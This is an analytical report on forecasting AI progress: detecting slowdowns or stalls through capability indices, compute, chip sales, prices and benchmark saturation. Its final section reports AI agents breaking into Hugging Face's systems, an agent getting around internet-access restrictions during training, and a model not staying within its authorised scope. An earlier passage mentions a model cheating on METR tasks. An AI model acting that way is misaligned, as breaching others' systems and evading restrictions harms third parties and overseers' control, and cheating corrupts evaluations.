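The forecasts so far also assume that a little more compute produces a little more progress. But some advances might require a training run of a minimum size. If a new method worked only in a run ten times larger than anyone could pay for, spending half the required amount would not produce half the advance. Developers would also struggle to raise the money, because they couldn't demonstrate the benefit in a smaller run.

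However, the required run would get cheaper over time. The table shows how long developers would have to wait if their spending stayed flat. In the last column, software efficiency at first grows 3.5-fold a year, then slows according to the ideas-production equation, with β between 0.5 and 1.

| How far the required run exceeds the budget | Wait with cheaper hardware alone | Wait with cheaper hardware and better software |
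|---|---|---|
| 10× | 5.8 years | 1.7–1.9 years |
| 100× | 11.5 years | 3.9–4.5 years |
| 1,000× | 17.3 years | 6.4–7.4 years |

A company could also shorten the wait by concentrating its compute. If it gave final training runs half of its research compute instead of a tenth, it could immediately do a training run five times larger. That would reduce a tenfold gap to a twofold one, which cheaper hardware would close in under two years even without better software. However, the company would have to run far fewer experiments.

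A stall of this kind would also require that nothing else could improve capabilities during the wait and that better software could not make a smaller run sufficient. There is little evidence so far that capabilities advance in such steps. In the Llama and Qwen families, the time horizon rose smoothly with compute over about four orders of magnitude. A single ability may appear suddenly as models grow, but if many abilities appear at different sizes, overall capability would still rise fairly smoothly.

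### Running out of data

Money cannot easily solve a shortage of good training text, because people write only so much of it. A scaling law that separates the size of a model from its data shows how a shortage would affect progress:

L = L₀ + u · N^(−p) + v · D^(−p)

N is the number of model parameters, D is the amount of training data, and u, v and p are constants. Training compute is roughly proportional to N × D. Developers normally increase N and D together. If D stops growing, a larger model can shrink only the first of the two avoidable terms.

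With p = 0.1, this gives the same returns as the earlier example, in which each tenfold increase in compute cut the avoidable loss by 11%. The table assumes that the two terms contribute equally to the avoidable loss when data runs out.

| Avoidable loss that remains | Compute needed if data keeps growing | Compute needed if data is fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 89% | 10× | 12× |
| 79% | 100× | 200× |
| 71% | 1,000× | 6,500× |
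| 63% | 10,000× | 660,000× |
| 50% | About 1,000,000× | No amount is enough |

A data shortage causes little delay at first. If training compute grows 4.5-fold a year, the first step arrives about a month late and the third more than a year late. Eventually, though, the lack of data limits progress no matter how much compute is added. Running out of data would therefore look like a slowdown for several years before it became a stall.

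A shortage of human-written text would limit progress only if developers found no other data. They can also train on images, video and AI-generated text, and better methods can extract more from the same text. In reinforcement learning, models generate their own practice material, which works best in subjects where a computer can check the answer, such as mathematics and programming. A shortage is therefore more likely to stop progress in fields where good answers are hard to check than to stop it everywhere.

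### Recent judgements

Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern deep learning, told The Guardian there was "a clear possibility that we will hit a wall", meaning a difficulty that researchers don't foresee and can't quickly solve. He considered this unlikely and expected progress to continue. He also warned that a wall could cause a financial crash, because many investors expect advances to continue at roughly the current pace. A crash could then cut research funding, leaving fewer chips available to work on the problem.

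In November 2026, Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) published its latest five-yearly assessment. Its panel of 12 experts concluded that scaling had driven the main advances of the past five years but was running short of new, high-quality data, and that frontier models had become too expensive to train, according to *Stanford AI100 report* (Constantin, 2026). The panel also wrote that "AI is not yet paying its way" and found that its economic impact did not yet show up in macroeconomic data or company returns.

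The panel expected developers to rely more on better algorithms, smaller models and longer reasoning, and it did not predict a stall. *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (Smith, 2026) lists the panel's takeaways in full. In the final one, the panel expects the next five years to be as surprising as the last five if the current pace continues. If Ord is right about the cost of longer reasoning, however, relying on it will be expensive, and better algorithms will have to contribute more.

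The table summarises how each cause would affect progress:

| Cause | Slowdown or stall | Speed of onset | Reversible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of funding | Slowdown at first; a stall after about four years, or sooner if research loses most of its compute | Months for chip orders, longer for installed compute | Yes, but rebuilding supply takes years |
| Ceiling in the method | Stall | Gradual, over two years or more | Only with a new method |
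| Rising cost of reasoning | Slowdown | Gradual, as reinforcement learning takes up more of the training budget | Partly, through better methods and cheaper chips |
| A step too large to fund | Stall, if nothing else improves | Sudden | Yes, within about two to seven years for gaps of 10× to 1,000× |
| Running out of data | Slowdown, then a stall where no substitute exists | Several years | Yes, if developers find new data or need less of it |

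## How long a change of pace takes to show in the data

A funding bust or a limit to what the method can achieve would take time to show in the ECI. Each new model gives one imprecise measurement of the frontier, and observers need several to tell slower progress from noise. At the recent rate of releases, even a halving of the pace takes about a year to detect.

### The slope since 2024

The best ECI score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and by about 15 afterwards, according to Epoch AI. Estimates vary with the period and models included. Epoch AI's *Machine Learning Trends* gave 15.5 points a year in December 2025, with a 90% interval of 13 to 18. A later fit by Epoch AI gives 14 points a year for the 13 reasoning models that set records between September 2024 and June 2026, from OpenAI's o1-mini to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

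The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* counts 17 changes of leading model since February 2024, with a median stay at the top of about seven weeks. The longest stay, by o1, lasted a little over three months, so six months without a new leader would be a clear warning. Frequent changes do not prove fast progress, however, because a new leader may be only slightly better. GPT-5 Pro took the lead from GPT-5 in October 2025 by only 0.3 points.

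### The error in a fitted slope

To measure the pace, a forecaster fits a straight line to the scores of n models released over T years. If the scores scatter around the line with a standard deviation of σ, the standard error of the slope is

σ / √(sum of squared distances of the release dates from their mean)

For evenly spread releases, that sum is about nT²/12, which gives

standard error ≈ σ√12 / (T√n)

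Waiting longer makes the estimated pace more precise because it lengthens the period and adds releases. If models come out at a steady rate, the error in the estimate is proportional to 1/T^1.5, where T is the length of the period, so doubling the period cuts the error by nearly two thirds.

The table assumes σ = 1.5 points and seven releases a year. Its last column is the chance of confusing full pace (15 points a year) with half pace (7.5) when the forecaster puts the dividing line halfway, at 11.25. This line is also the upper limit for a slowdown under the definitions used here.

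| Time since the change | Releases | Standard error, points a year | Chance of confusing full and half pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 3–4 | 5.6 | 25% |
| 9 months | 5 | 3.0 | 11% |
| 12 months | 7 | 2.0 | 3% |
| 18 months | 10–11 | 1.1 | Below 0.1% |

After six months, a measured slope of 7.5 points a year has a 95% interval of about −4 to 19, which includes zero, half pace and full pace. After twelve months, the interval is about 4 to 11, which includes only half pace. Confirming a complete stop takes longer because the measured slope has to fall below a limit close to zero. Even after 18 months, a true slope of zero has about an 8% chance of measuring above that limit.

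These figures assume that the pace changes abruptly and that the forecaster knows when. A gradual slowdown takes longer to detect. Under the 1/t decay described earlier, the pace still averages 12 points a year in the first year. That is only one and a half standard errors below full pace, so the slowdown becomes clear after about 15 to 18 months. A forecaster who doesn't know the starting date, and searches the data for the one that makes a slowdown look most likely, will raise more false alarms.

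A very large change can show sooner. Epoch AI publishes a 90% prediction interval for the next leading model's score. If progress had stopped after Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, new models would have scored below that interval from early September. If the pace had halved, the expected score would have reached the lower limit only in mid-December, and a model released then would have had an even chance of scoring above it.

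### Which releases to count

A series that includes only record-setting models cannot fall, because it leaves out any new model that scores below the leader. An observer needs to see those disappointing models. Luck also pushes records upwards. Suppose progress stops and companies release ten or eleven equally capable models over the next 18 months, each with a random error of 1.5 points. The best of them will score about 2.3 points above the true level on average, slightly more than the 2.25 points that separate a stall from a slowdown. Random error alone could therefore make a stall look like a slowdown.

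Choosing the models by a rule that ignores their scores fixes this problem. Epoch AI used the main numbered releases of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in one analysis. A similar rule, which leaves out smaller models and OpenAI's "Pro" versions, selects 15 models from GPT-5 in August 2025 to Claude Opus 5 in July 2026. A line fitted to their scores in Epoch AI's data rises 14.0 points a year, with a standard error of 1.5. The scores scatter around the line by 1.5 points, so the σ in the table is realistic.

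Summer 2026 shows how the two series differ. Between late April and the end of August, the record rose by only 0.8 points, while the trend implied 5. The record series has one new entry from those four months, Claude Fable 5. The wider series also includes GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, which scored about a point lower, so it gives better evidence of a pause. The pause ended in September, when GPT-6 Astra scored 166, slightly above the trend.

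The formula also treats the errors as independent, but they are correlated because successive models from one company often share training methods and most leading models are scored on the same tests. If neighbouring errors have a correlation of 0.5, seven releases contain about as much information as two or three independent ones. The standard error after a year is then about 3.4 points instead of 2, and it takes roughly 17 months to fall to 2.

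A test that overrates every model by the same amount doesn't change the slope. But if Epoch AI adds tests that happen to suit the newest models, the slope rises, and further model releases will not average the error out.

### The quiet year after GPT-4

In early 2024, the index would have given a false alarm. GPT-4 scored 126.2 in March 2023, and the first model to overtake it, Claude 3 Opus, scored 126.5 in February 2024. Other editions of the index put the gain at about one point, but in either case the top score barely rose in almost a year.

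Growth in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) then sped up, and by December 2024 o1 had reached 142.7, a gain of 16 points in under ten months. Epoch AI dates the acceleration in the ECI to April 2024 and a similar one in METR's time horizon to October 2024. If both series reflect the same change, its date is uncertain by about six months even in hindsight.

Choosing different releases would not have solved the problem. Other companies were improving quickly, but mainly by catching up. The best score outside OpenAI rose from 110 for Meta's LLaMA-65B in February 2023 to 121 for Anthropic's Claude Instant in August. A trend line through every company's models would have shown rapid progress, while one through OpenAI's models would have been flat, because GPT-4 Turbo scored about the same as the first GPT-4. With only one company at the frontier, observers could not tell whether it had reached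 a limit or had not yet released its next model.

The scores were also imprecise. The 90% interval was 121 to 130 for GPT-4 and 122 to 129 for Claude 3 Opus, so the data were consistent with a true gain of five or six points.

The 18-month requirement in the definition of a stall would have prevented this mistake. After 12 months, the gain was 0.3 points, which was below the limit. Under a 12-month requirement, this would have counted as a stall just before progress accelerated. OpenAI released o1-mini, which was more than 10 points above GPT-4, two days before the 18 months were up.

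### The scaling wall of late 2024

In November 2024, several news outlets reported that the leading companies were getting smaller gains than they had hoped for from larger pretraining runs, and many commentators concluded that AI had hit a wall. The ECI, which Epoch AI calculated only later, shows no pause at that time. The best score had risen by about 8 points between May and September, and o1 added another 6 in December.

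The reports may still have been right about pretraining. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI built with much more pretraining compute than its predecessors, scored 137.6 in February 2025, 5 points below o1. Epoch AI finds that models without reasoning training improved by only 6 points a year. Progress continued because companies had found that they could also improve their models with reasoning training.

In October 2025, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl wrote in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that the year's gains had come largely without larger training runs. Leading systems' scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, had risen from about 5% in January to 25%. They took this as a sign that capabilities were more likely to keep improving than to level off.

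The commentators had treated diminishing returns from one method as evidence that the whole frontier was slowing. A forecaster can avoid this mistake by checking such reports against a broad measure of capability. Rapid gains from a new method can also hide the fact that an older one has stopped working, and the slowdown will then appear only when the new gains run out.

### Tests that reach their ceiling

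A test can also make steady progress look like a stall. With the difficulty and slope given earlier for ARC-AGI, a model's expected score on it changes as follows:

| Model's ECI | Expected score | Gain on the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 72% | – |
| 155 | 88% | 16 points |
| 160 | 96% | 7 points |
| 165 | 98% | 3 points |
| 170 | 99% | 1 point |

Each row is an equal step in capability, but the score gains shrink to almost nothing. Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, which is often too short to compare the pace before and after a change.

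FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, went from hard to nearly solved within a year. In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10%. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* puts GPT-5.5 at about 75% and Claude Fable 5 at 88%. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored about 98%, leaving one of the 43 problems unsolved, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, so it can no longer measure progress. The last gain was 10 percentage points, compared with 13 for the one before. On the ECI's scale, it was about twice as large as the previous gain, although a single problem makes a big difference this close to 100%.

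METR's time horizon has a similar problem. To estimate it, METR needs enough tasks both shorter and longer than a model's horizon. If a model succeeds on most of the longest tasks, the estimate depends on a few results and on the assumed shape of the curve. Globaia, a website that charts AI trends, shows METR's frontier at roughly 17 hours in April 2026, just past METR's 16-hour limit for reliable measurements. If later readings stay close to 17 hours, the models may have stopped improving or the tasks may be too short.

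The time horizon METR estimated for GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 also depended on how METR treated runs in which the model cheated. The estimate is lower if those runs count as failures than if they count as successes. If cheating becomes more common, evaluators who count it as failure could see a slowdown where others looking at the same runs do not.

The ECI is less exposed to saturation because Epoch AI can add harder tests, but its scores have also become less precise. The 90% interval for a record-setting model widened from about 3 points for o3 in April 2025 to more than 6 for Claude Fable 5. Some of this widening is unavoidable, since uncertainty grows with distance from the two scores that fix the scale, but saturated tests probably contribute too. If σ doubled to 3 points, it would take about 19 months instead of 12 to estimate the pace with a standard error of 2 points a year.

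A simple precaution is to look separately at tests on which the best models still fail about half the questions. If scores on those tests are also flat, the cause is not that models are nearing the maximum score.

### Telling an S-curve from an exponential

An S-curve looks almost the same as an exponential until it gets close to its ceiling. If the time horizon is h, the ceiling is H and the starting horizon was far below it, the S-curve has fallen behind the exponential by

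log₂(1 / (1 − h/H)) doublings

When the horizon is at a tenth of its ceiling, the shortfall is 0.15 doublings, or under one ECI point. At a quarter it is 0.4 doublings, or about 2 points, and at half it is one doubling, or 5 points. With a scatter of 1.5 points, a forecaster would start to see the bend in the ECI at about a quarter of the ceiling, when the horizon has at most two doublings left.

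A slowdown is even harder to detect early in METR's measurements. The 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, or 3.6 doublings, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.9 doublings. One reading that imprecise could not reliably reveal the bend even halfway to the ceiling, which helps explain why the S-curve that Ge and colleagues fitted in 2025 failed so soon. Such data can rule out a ceiling that models have already passed, but they cannot show whether there is one several doublings away.

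Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) is a more careful comparison, but it is about a speed-up rather than a slowdown. Epoch AI fitted eight curves to four capability measures and tested how well each curve predicted later results, mainly over the next six months. On the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics tests, two straight lines did best overall, one for reasoning models and one for the others. The line for reasoning models was two to three times as steep and started with a jump. Several accelerating curves did nearly as well, so Epoch AI could not determine the growth rate precisely.

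None of the eight curves levels off. Epoch AI allowed most of the curved ones to bend only upwards, and only the fits made of separate straight lines could have shown a slowdown. The results are good evidence that progress sped up, but they don't show whether progress will eventually reach a ceiling.

The fourth measure, based on WeirdML, showed no acceleration. That test gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so it might have missed a real change.

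*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* also notes that its method for detecting accelerations assumes the pace changed on a single date, while real changes may be more gradual. The forum essay *General capability* compares ECI points with IQ points, whose size depends on modelling assumptions. A step from 150 to 155 may not represent the same improvement as one from 130 to 135, so a change in the index's slope could come from the scale rather than the models.

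### Forecasts against results

Whether progress looks slow also depends on what people expected. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys AI experts and superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting tournaments), and its 2026 questions included METR's 80% time horizon. The institute concluded that recent benchmark results suggested its median expert was substantially underestimating progress. Progress could slow down and still exceed such a forecast, which is another reason to measure against a fixed reference rate.

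The 80% horizon is shorter than the 50% horizon, so METR's tasks can measure it for longer as models improve, which helps in detecting a change. But success on those tasks may not carry over to real work. Naam, who found much slower progress in OpenAI's internal data, argues that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks because evaluators can score them automatically. Experts may therefore have been too cautious about progress on the benchmark, and forecasters who extended its trend may have been too optimistic about progress on real work.

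### Readings since October 2026

The newest scores suggest faster progress. Globaia puts Claude Fable 5.2 at 174 in November 2026, 8 points above GPT-6 Astra's score in September. Epoch AI's trend implied about 168 for that date, and the upper end of its 90% prediction interval was about 174. Globaia's version of the index has GPT-4 at 122 instead of 126, so scores may not be exactly comparable across editions.

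One score at the edge of the interval is weak evidence of a new trend. A single model 6 points above the line at the end of a one-year period raises the fitted slope by roughly 4 points a year. The other November releases make the current level more certain but add little information about the slope, because they came out so close together. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists new flagships from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI within ten days.

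METR's latest capability update, which Kinniment and colleagues published on 20 November, covers public models, while its assessment of Anthropic also included unreleased ones. According to Globaia, the speed-up METR found at Anthropic was from about 15 ECI points a year before October 2025 to about 29 since. The 95% interval for the later rate is about 22 to 42. Although this estimate covers a full year, it is almost as imprecise as the six-month case in the table, partly because a single company releases fewer models.

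Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports two possible reasons why the estimated speed-up fell to 1.4 times when METR added other companies' models. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated the speed of progress across the industry, which would make 1.4 closer to the truth. Anthropic's models may instead be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models, which would make 1.4 too low.

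A single jump could also produce the steeper line. A jump of J points in the middle of a period of T years raises the fitted slope by 1.5 × J/T, so a jump of about 9 points would raise the slope from 15 points a year to 29. Once the jump had dropped out of the period, the slope would fall back to 15, and an observer might mistake this for a slowdown.

Globaia cites three writers at the publication Scheme who note that a one-off jump fits METR's data just as well as AI systems speeding up their own development does. The writers expect superintelligence around 2030 instead of 2027 if the jump came from one larger training run and the lasting speed-up is only 1.2 to 1.5 times. With seven comparable releases a year, a forecaster who starts a new series in November 2026 could tell a pace of 15 points a year from one of 29 after about eight months, in July 2027.

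## Which indicators separate a slowdown from a stall

The best ECI score takes about a year to show that progress has slowed, and it doesn't show why. Figures on compute, prices and costs help explain the slowdown, and they also make it easier to recognise a saturated test or a deliberate pause.

The table lists nine indicators. The delay is the time until the first figures that could reflect a change are available, and confirming the change takes longer. Open-weight models are models that anyone can download and run.

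| Indicator | What it measures | Main publisher | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research compute | Yearly growth in compute for training and experiments | Company accounts; Epoch AI | About two months for listed companies, longer for others |
| Research share | Part of a company's compute that goes to research | Epoch AI | Up to a year |
| Chip sales | Computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter | Epoch AI | One to four months |
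| Largest data centre | Computing power of the largest site, and opening dates of planned ones | Epoch AI | Weeks; planned dates give a year or more of warning |
| Software efficiency | Capability per unit of training compute | Academic researchers | A year or more |
| Price of a fixed capability | Cost of reaching a given test score | Epoch AI; academic researchers | Three to six months |
| Cost of running the best model | Cost of completing a benchmark with the top-scoring model | Benchmark operators | Weeks after a release |
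| Gains per release | Rise in the ECI and in its versions for single fields | Epoch AI | Weeks after a release |
| Open-weight gap | Distance between the best closed and open-weight models | Epoch AI | Weeks after a release |

The next table shows the expected indicator readings under five conditions. These expectations follow from the models of progress and from how companies buy and use compute. They can't yet be checked against a real stall because nobody has observed one.

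| Indicator | Cost-driven slowdown | Stall from lost funding | Ceiling in the method | Test at its ceiling | Pause for safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research compute | Grows 1.5- to 2-fold a year | Flat or falling | Keeps growing fast at first | Normal | Capacity grows, but some of it is idle or serves customers |
| Research share | Steady or slightly lower | Falls sharply | Steady at first | Normal | Falls briefly |
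| Chip sales | Growth slows towards 1.5-fold | Fall | Keep growing until investors lose faith | Normal | Normal, unless the pause is long |
| Largest data centre | New sites open later | Owners cancel sites | On schedule at first | On schedule | On schedule |
| Software efficiency | Rises more slowly | Rises much more slowly | Rises only for existing capabilities | Normal | Rises where research continues |
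| Price of a fixed capability | Keeps falling | Keeps falling | Keeps falling, then more slowly | Keeps falling | Keeps falling |
| Cost of running the best model | Rises more slowly | Flat | Rises with little gain | Rises with no gain on this test | Flat until releases resume |
| Gains per release | Smaller in most fields | Smaller, then near zero | Near zero in most fields | Zero on this test, normal on harder ones | None at the paused company, normal elsewhere |
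| Open-weight gap | Narrows, then steadies | Narrows, unless open developers lose funding too | Closes | Closes on this test only | Narrows, then reopens |

### Compute, chips and data centres

Outsiders can estimate research compute well only for companies that publish accounts. Epoch AI could report by mid-November that Anthropic had spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Its estimate of Google DeepMind's compute at the end of 2025 ranges from about 1 million to 2.5 million H100-equivalents, which is so wide that a year of growth could go undetected.

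The earlier forecasts suggest two thresholds. If the growth of research compute falls from 4-fold to 2-fold a year, progress slows enough to count as a slowdown, even if all the extra progress since 2024 continues. The long-run rule implies a stall if growth falls below about 1.3-fold a year. Research compute grows 2-fold a year when spending rises by 34% a year, and 1.3-fold when spending falls by 13%, assuming current gains in performance per dollar and a constant research share.

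A company can also cut research without cutting its compute bill. Epoch AI separates research compute from other spending at only three companies (Anthropic, MiniMax and Z.ai), and its Anthropic figures come from press reports. Experiments can also get less compute even when research's share of spending stays steady. OpenAI's researchers use coding agents that run on chips that could otherwise run experiments, and Epoch AI found that this use, valued at customer prices, had recently doubled about every month.

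Chip sales cover the whole industry. The computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI sees some evidence of a further slowdown, but it is not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between generations of chips. Nvidia had started shipping its new Rubin chips but had not booked any sales of them by the end of July, so the next two or three quarters will be more informative than the last two. Better chips alone account for 1.5-fold growth a year. If growth stays below that once Rubin sales have begun, buyers are spending no more than before.

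Raw computing power can understate how much useful capacity companies are adding. According to Epoch AI, capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for computing power. The larger figure comes from an index that also includes memory and the connections between chips. The difference matters for research because models generate huge amounts of text during reasoning training.

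Data centres give the earliest warning, since developers have to plan them years ahead. Epoch AI calculates that the record for the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or 3.3-fold growth a year. If Meta's Hyperion site opens on schedule in January 2028 and sets the record, the record will have doubled about every ten and a half months since Colossus 2. If it opens a year late and nobody builds a larger site first, growth in the record will fall to 1.5-fold a year.

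A loss of funding would show first as fewer new data centres being started. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the upfront cost of a one-gigawatt data centre at $38 billion and the yearly running cost at only $0.9 billion, so owners have good reason to keep finished sites open. The same source projected in June that capital spending at five large technology companies would overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. They would then have to draw on savings or raise outside money to keep building.

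### Software efficiency

Software efficiency would be the most useful indicator if research compute stopped growing, but it is the hardest to measure. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* finds that existing estimates of efficiency growth differ by a factor of ten.

To measure how much this uncertainty matters, the paper also simulates whether AI progress could keep accelerating with fixed compute and a fixed number of human researchers. It does in 49% of the simulations overall, but in none of those with the slowest fifth of efficiency growth and in 85% of those with the fastest fifth. Knowing the true rate of efficiency growth would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, while knowing all the other inputs together would remove only 24%.

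Published estimates of efficiency growth are too imprecise to give a reliable warning. Whitfill and colleagues' central estimate is 3.5-fold growth a year, but their interval starts at 1.9-fold, so growth could fall to 2-fold and still be within it. Forecasters can detect a change better by comparing successive estimates made with the same method, because constant errors cancel out.

### The price of old capabilities

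The rate at which existing capabilities fall in price is an indirect measure of software efficiency. If a capability gets cheaper faster than chips do, better software is probably part of the reason, although sellers may also be cutting their margins. Researchers agree that these prices have fallen but disagree widely about how fast.

Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of AI performance falls 13-fold a year. For each performance level on five benchmarks, it finds the cheapest model that reaches that level and counts all the text the model generates, as Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias* (roughly, "Neither electricity nor batteries") describes. In one example, the cost of answering PhD-level science questions at a fixed accuracy fell more than 700-fold in under 18 months, from $0.30 to $0.0004 per question. The average trend implies a drop of less than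 50-fold over the same period.

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, find that prices fall 5- to 10-fold a year. They count the full cost of running a benchmark, using models that offered the best value when they came out. Part of the fall comes from competition and cheaper chips. To remove these effects, they look only at open-weight models, which many companies can sell, and divide by the gain in hardware. That leaves an estimated gain from better algorithms of about 3-fold a year, with 90% intervals from roughly 1.5-fold to 7- or 8-fold. For programming, they have too little data to rule out that prices did not fall at all.

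Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, estimates a much slower fall of about 40% a year, or 1.7-fold. Zhu follows list prices per token (a word or part of a word) across all benchmarked models on sale, adjusted for capability. The estimates rest on different quantities:

| Estimate | What it follows | Period | Yearly fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Cheapest model at a given score, per question | Since 2023 | 13-fold |
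| Gundlach and colleagues | Best-value models, per benchmark run | April 2024 to November 2025 | 5- to 10-fold |
| Zhu | Models across the whole market, per token | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.7-fold |

A buyer who always switches to the cheapest adequate model would see prices fall at roughly the first rate. Most buyers don't do this, so the third is closer to the rate for the market as a whole. Buyer behavior does not explain all of the disagreement, because the cheapest models in Zhu's own data also got cheaper more slowly than the other studies suggest. Zhu finds no clear fall in the price per completed task, but those data include only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch AI's list of the cheapest, too few to test Epoch AI's figure.

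A few months of flat prices are weak evidence that software has stopped improving. Zhu's index did not fall between January and July 2026, but the rental price of AI chips rose by about 30% in 2026, so sellers may have needed better software just to keep prices level. The index also moves in steps, and two months in 2025 account for half of its total change. Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* describes a similar pattern on FrontierMath, where costs barely moved for about a year and then dropped sharply in mid-2026.

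Epoch AI also found that the cost of a capability falls by 66% a quarter when a model first reaches it, but by only 32% a quarter two years later. Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* explains that these figures describe how the price of each capability changes as it ages. A new capability may sell at a premium until competitors catch up. Tom's Hardware misreads the figures as a sign that price cuts are fading over time.

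If the frontier stopped advancing, no new capabilities would enter the data and the existing ones would grow older. The average price fall could then slow from 13-fold a year towards about 5-fold, even if engineers were cutting costs as well as ever. Forecasters can better judge software efficiency by comparing capabilities of the same age. If their price per task falls less than 1.5-fold a year, cheaper hardware could account for the whole fall.

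### The cost of running the best model

Running the best available model has become more expensive, even as older capabilities get cheaper. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the cost of completing a benchmark with the top-scoring model rose 3- to 18-fold a year. OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task on one early test of its o3 model.

Rising costs might mean that developers are paying more and more for small gains, as they would near a ceiling. On the science questions in GPQA Diamond, performance at a constant cost improved about half as fast as performance overall. But on programming and competition mathematics, record scores rose only 12% to 14% faster than scores at a constant cost, so most of the gain in those fields did not come from spending more on each question.

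Costs also rise because models now attempt longer tasks. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, calculates that models complete tasks at their 50% time horizon for about 3% of what a person would cost, and that this share has not increased. Epoch AI, replying to Toby Ord, argues that harder tasks often need more steps. It also thinks that his data on reinforcement learning are limited and that the method has probably become much more efficient since o3.

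Cost relative to human labour is therefore a better indicator than cost alone. If that ratio rose from 3% to 10%, costs would have grown three times as fast as task length, and the case for a ceiling would be stronger. At 100%, a longer time horizon would no longer save customers money.

### Gains in unrelated fields

A limit in the method should hold back progress in most fields at once. Epoch AI's single-field versions of its index make this easier to check. In September, GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, below Claude Fable 5.1's 167, so software scores alone would have shown no advance from that release.

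The size of the gains is less certain than the ranking of the models. When Zhu removed six benchmarks that models might have seen in training, the ranking hardly changed (correlation 0.998). But under two of the three statistical treatments, the estimated yearly fall in price shrank by 0.40 to 0.51 on a logarithmic scale, because the distances between models had changed. Zhu uses a different capability scale from Epoch AI's, but any index of this kind could have the same weakness, so a slope that looks steady may partly reflect leaked test questions.

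Revising an index can also make the pace appear to change or hide a real change. Epoch AI moved the ECI to a new statistical method in November 2026, so a forecaster should compare scores only within the same edition. Epoch AI also tested six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. Repeating that test on later models would show whether benchmark gains carry over to useful work.

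### How quickly open-weight models catch up

Another indicator is how far open-weight models trail the frontier. If the frontier stops advancing, they should catch up, because their developers can copy methods the leaders have already found. Epoch AI puts the best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, 6 to 7 months behind closed models in cyber capabilities. Across all fields, Gundlach and colleagues cite a lag of a few months to a year.

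The lag in months between open-weight models and the closed frontier is a poor early warning of a stall. Suppose open-weight models follow the frontier's path 6.5 months behind, and the frontier stops improving. The lag stays the same for the next 6.5 months, then suddenly disappears when the open-weight models catch up.

The gap in ECI points starts to shrink as soon as the frontier slows or stops. At 15 points a year, a lag of 6.5 months equals about 8 points. If the frontier stops, the gap closes by 1.25 points a month and reaches zero after 6.5 months. If the frontier slows to half its pace, the gap settles at about 4 points. The two cases are about 4 points apart after half a year, although each company's scores scatter by around 1.5 points.

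A narrowing gap between frontier and open models does not show why the frontier stopped. The gap might also narrow because open developers sped up, so their own rate of progress needs checking. If open developers lost funding in a general bust, the gap could stay wide while nobody was advancing.

### The most telling combinations

**Inputs rise while capability stays flat.** This pattern suggests that the method has reached a ceiling. At about 15 ECI points for each tenfold increase in effective compute, a fourfold increase in training compute should add about 9 points even without better software. If leading developers had increased training compute that much and gained only 2 points, their methods would have stopped benefiting from more compute. A forecaster has to check training compute rather than total chips, since a company could have used the extra chips for experiments or agents.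 It also takes time for new capacity to lead to a released model.

**Flat inputs with rising efficiency point to a slowdown.** If compute stays constant, software growth starts at 3.5-fold a year and the difficulty exponent is 0.5, the ECI would rise by about 6 points in the first year. That is well below the reference rate of 15 points a year but far from a stall.

**One benchmark stays flat while harder ones rise.** This suggests that the flat score reflects the limits of the test rather than a stall in research. On a saturated test such as FrontierMath Tier 4, open-weight models will also seem to catch up, because the leading models have little room left to improve their scores.

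When several indicators have fallen, the order in which they fell helps distinguish a funding bust from a ceiling on capability. Chip orders should drop first in a funding bust, but if capability has hit a ceiling, they should drop only once investors notice that it has flattened. An observer who starts watching after chip orders have dropped and capability has flattened would find it much harder to tell the two causes apart.

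### The pauses of 2026

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped some work for safety reasons. After its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, OpenAI paused some reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. It also held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August, according to its report *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

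OpenAI paused work again in September, after an agent in a training run got around restrictions on internet access. This time the pause extended to other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported. Reuters then relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

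Without these disclosures, outsiders would have seen a large training run start late and an expected model fail to appear. A failed run or a method at its limit would have looked the same. The late-2024 reports of a scaling wall also began with disappointing work inside companies that outsiders could not examine.

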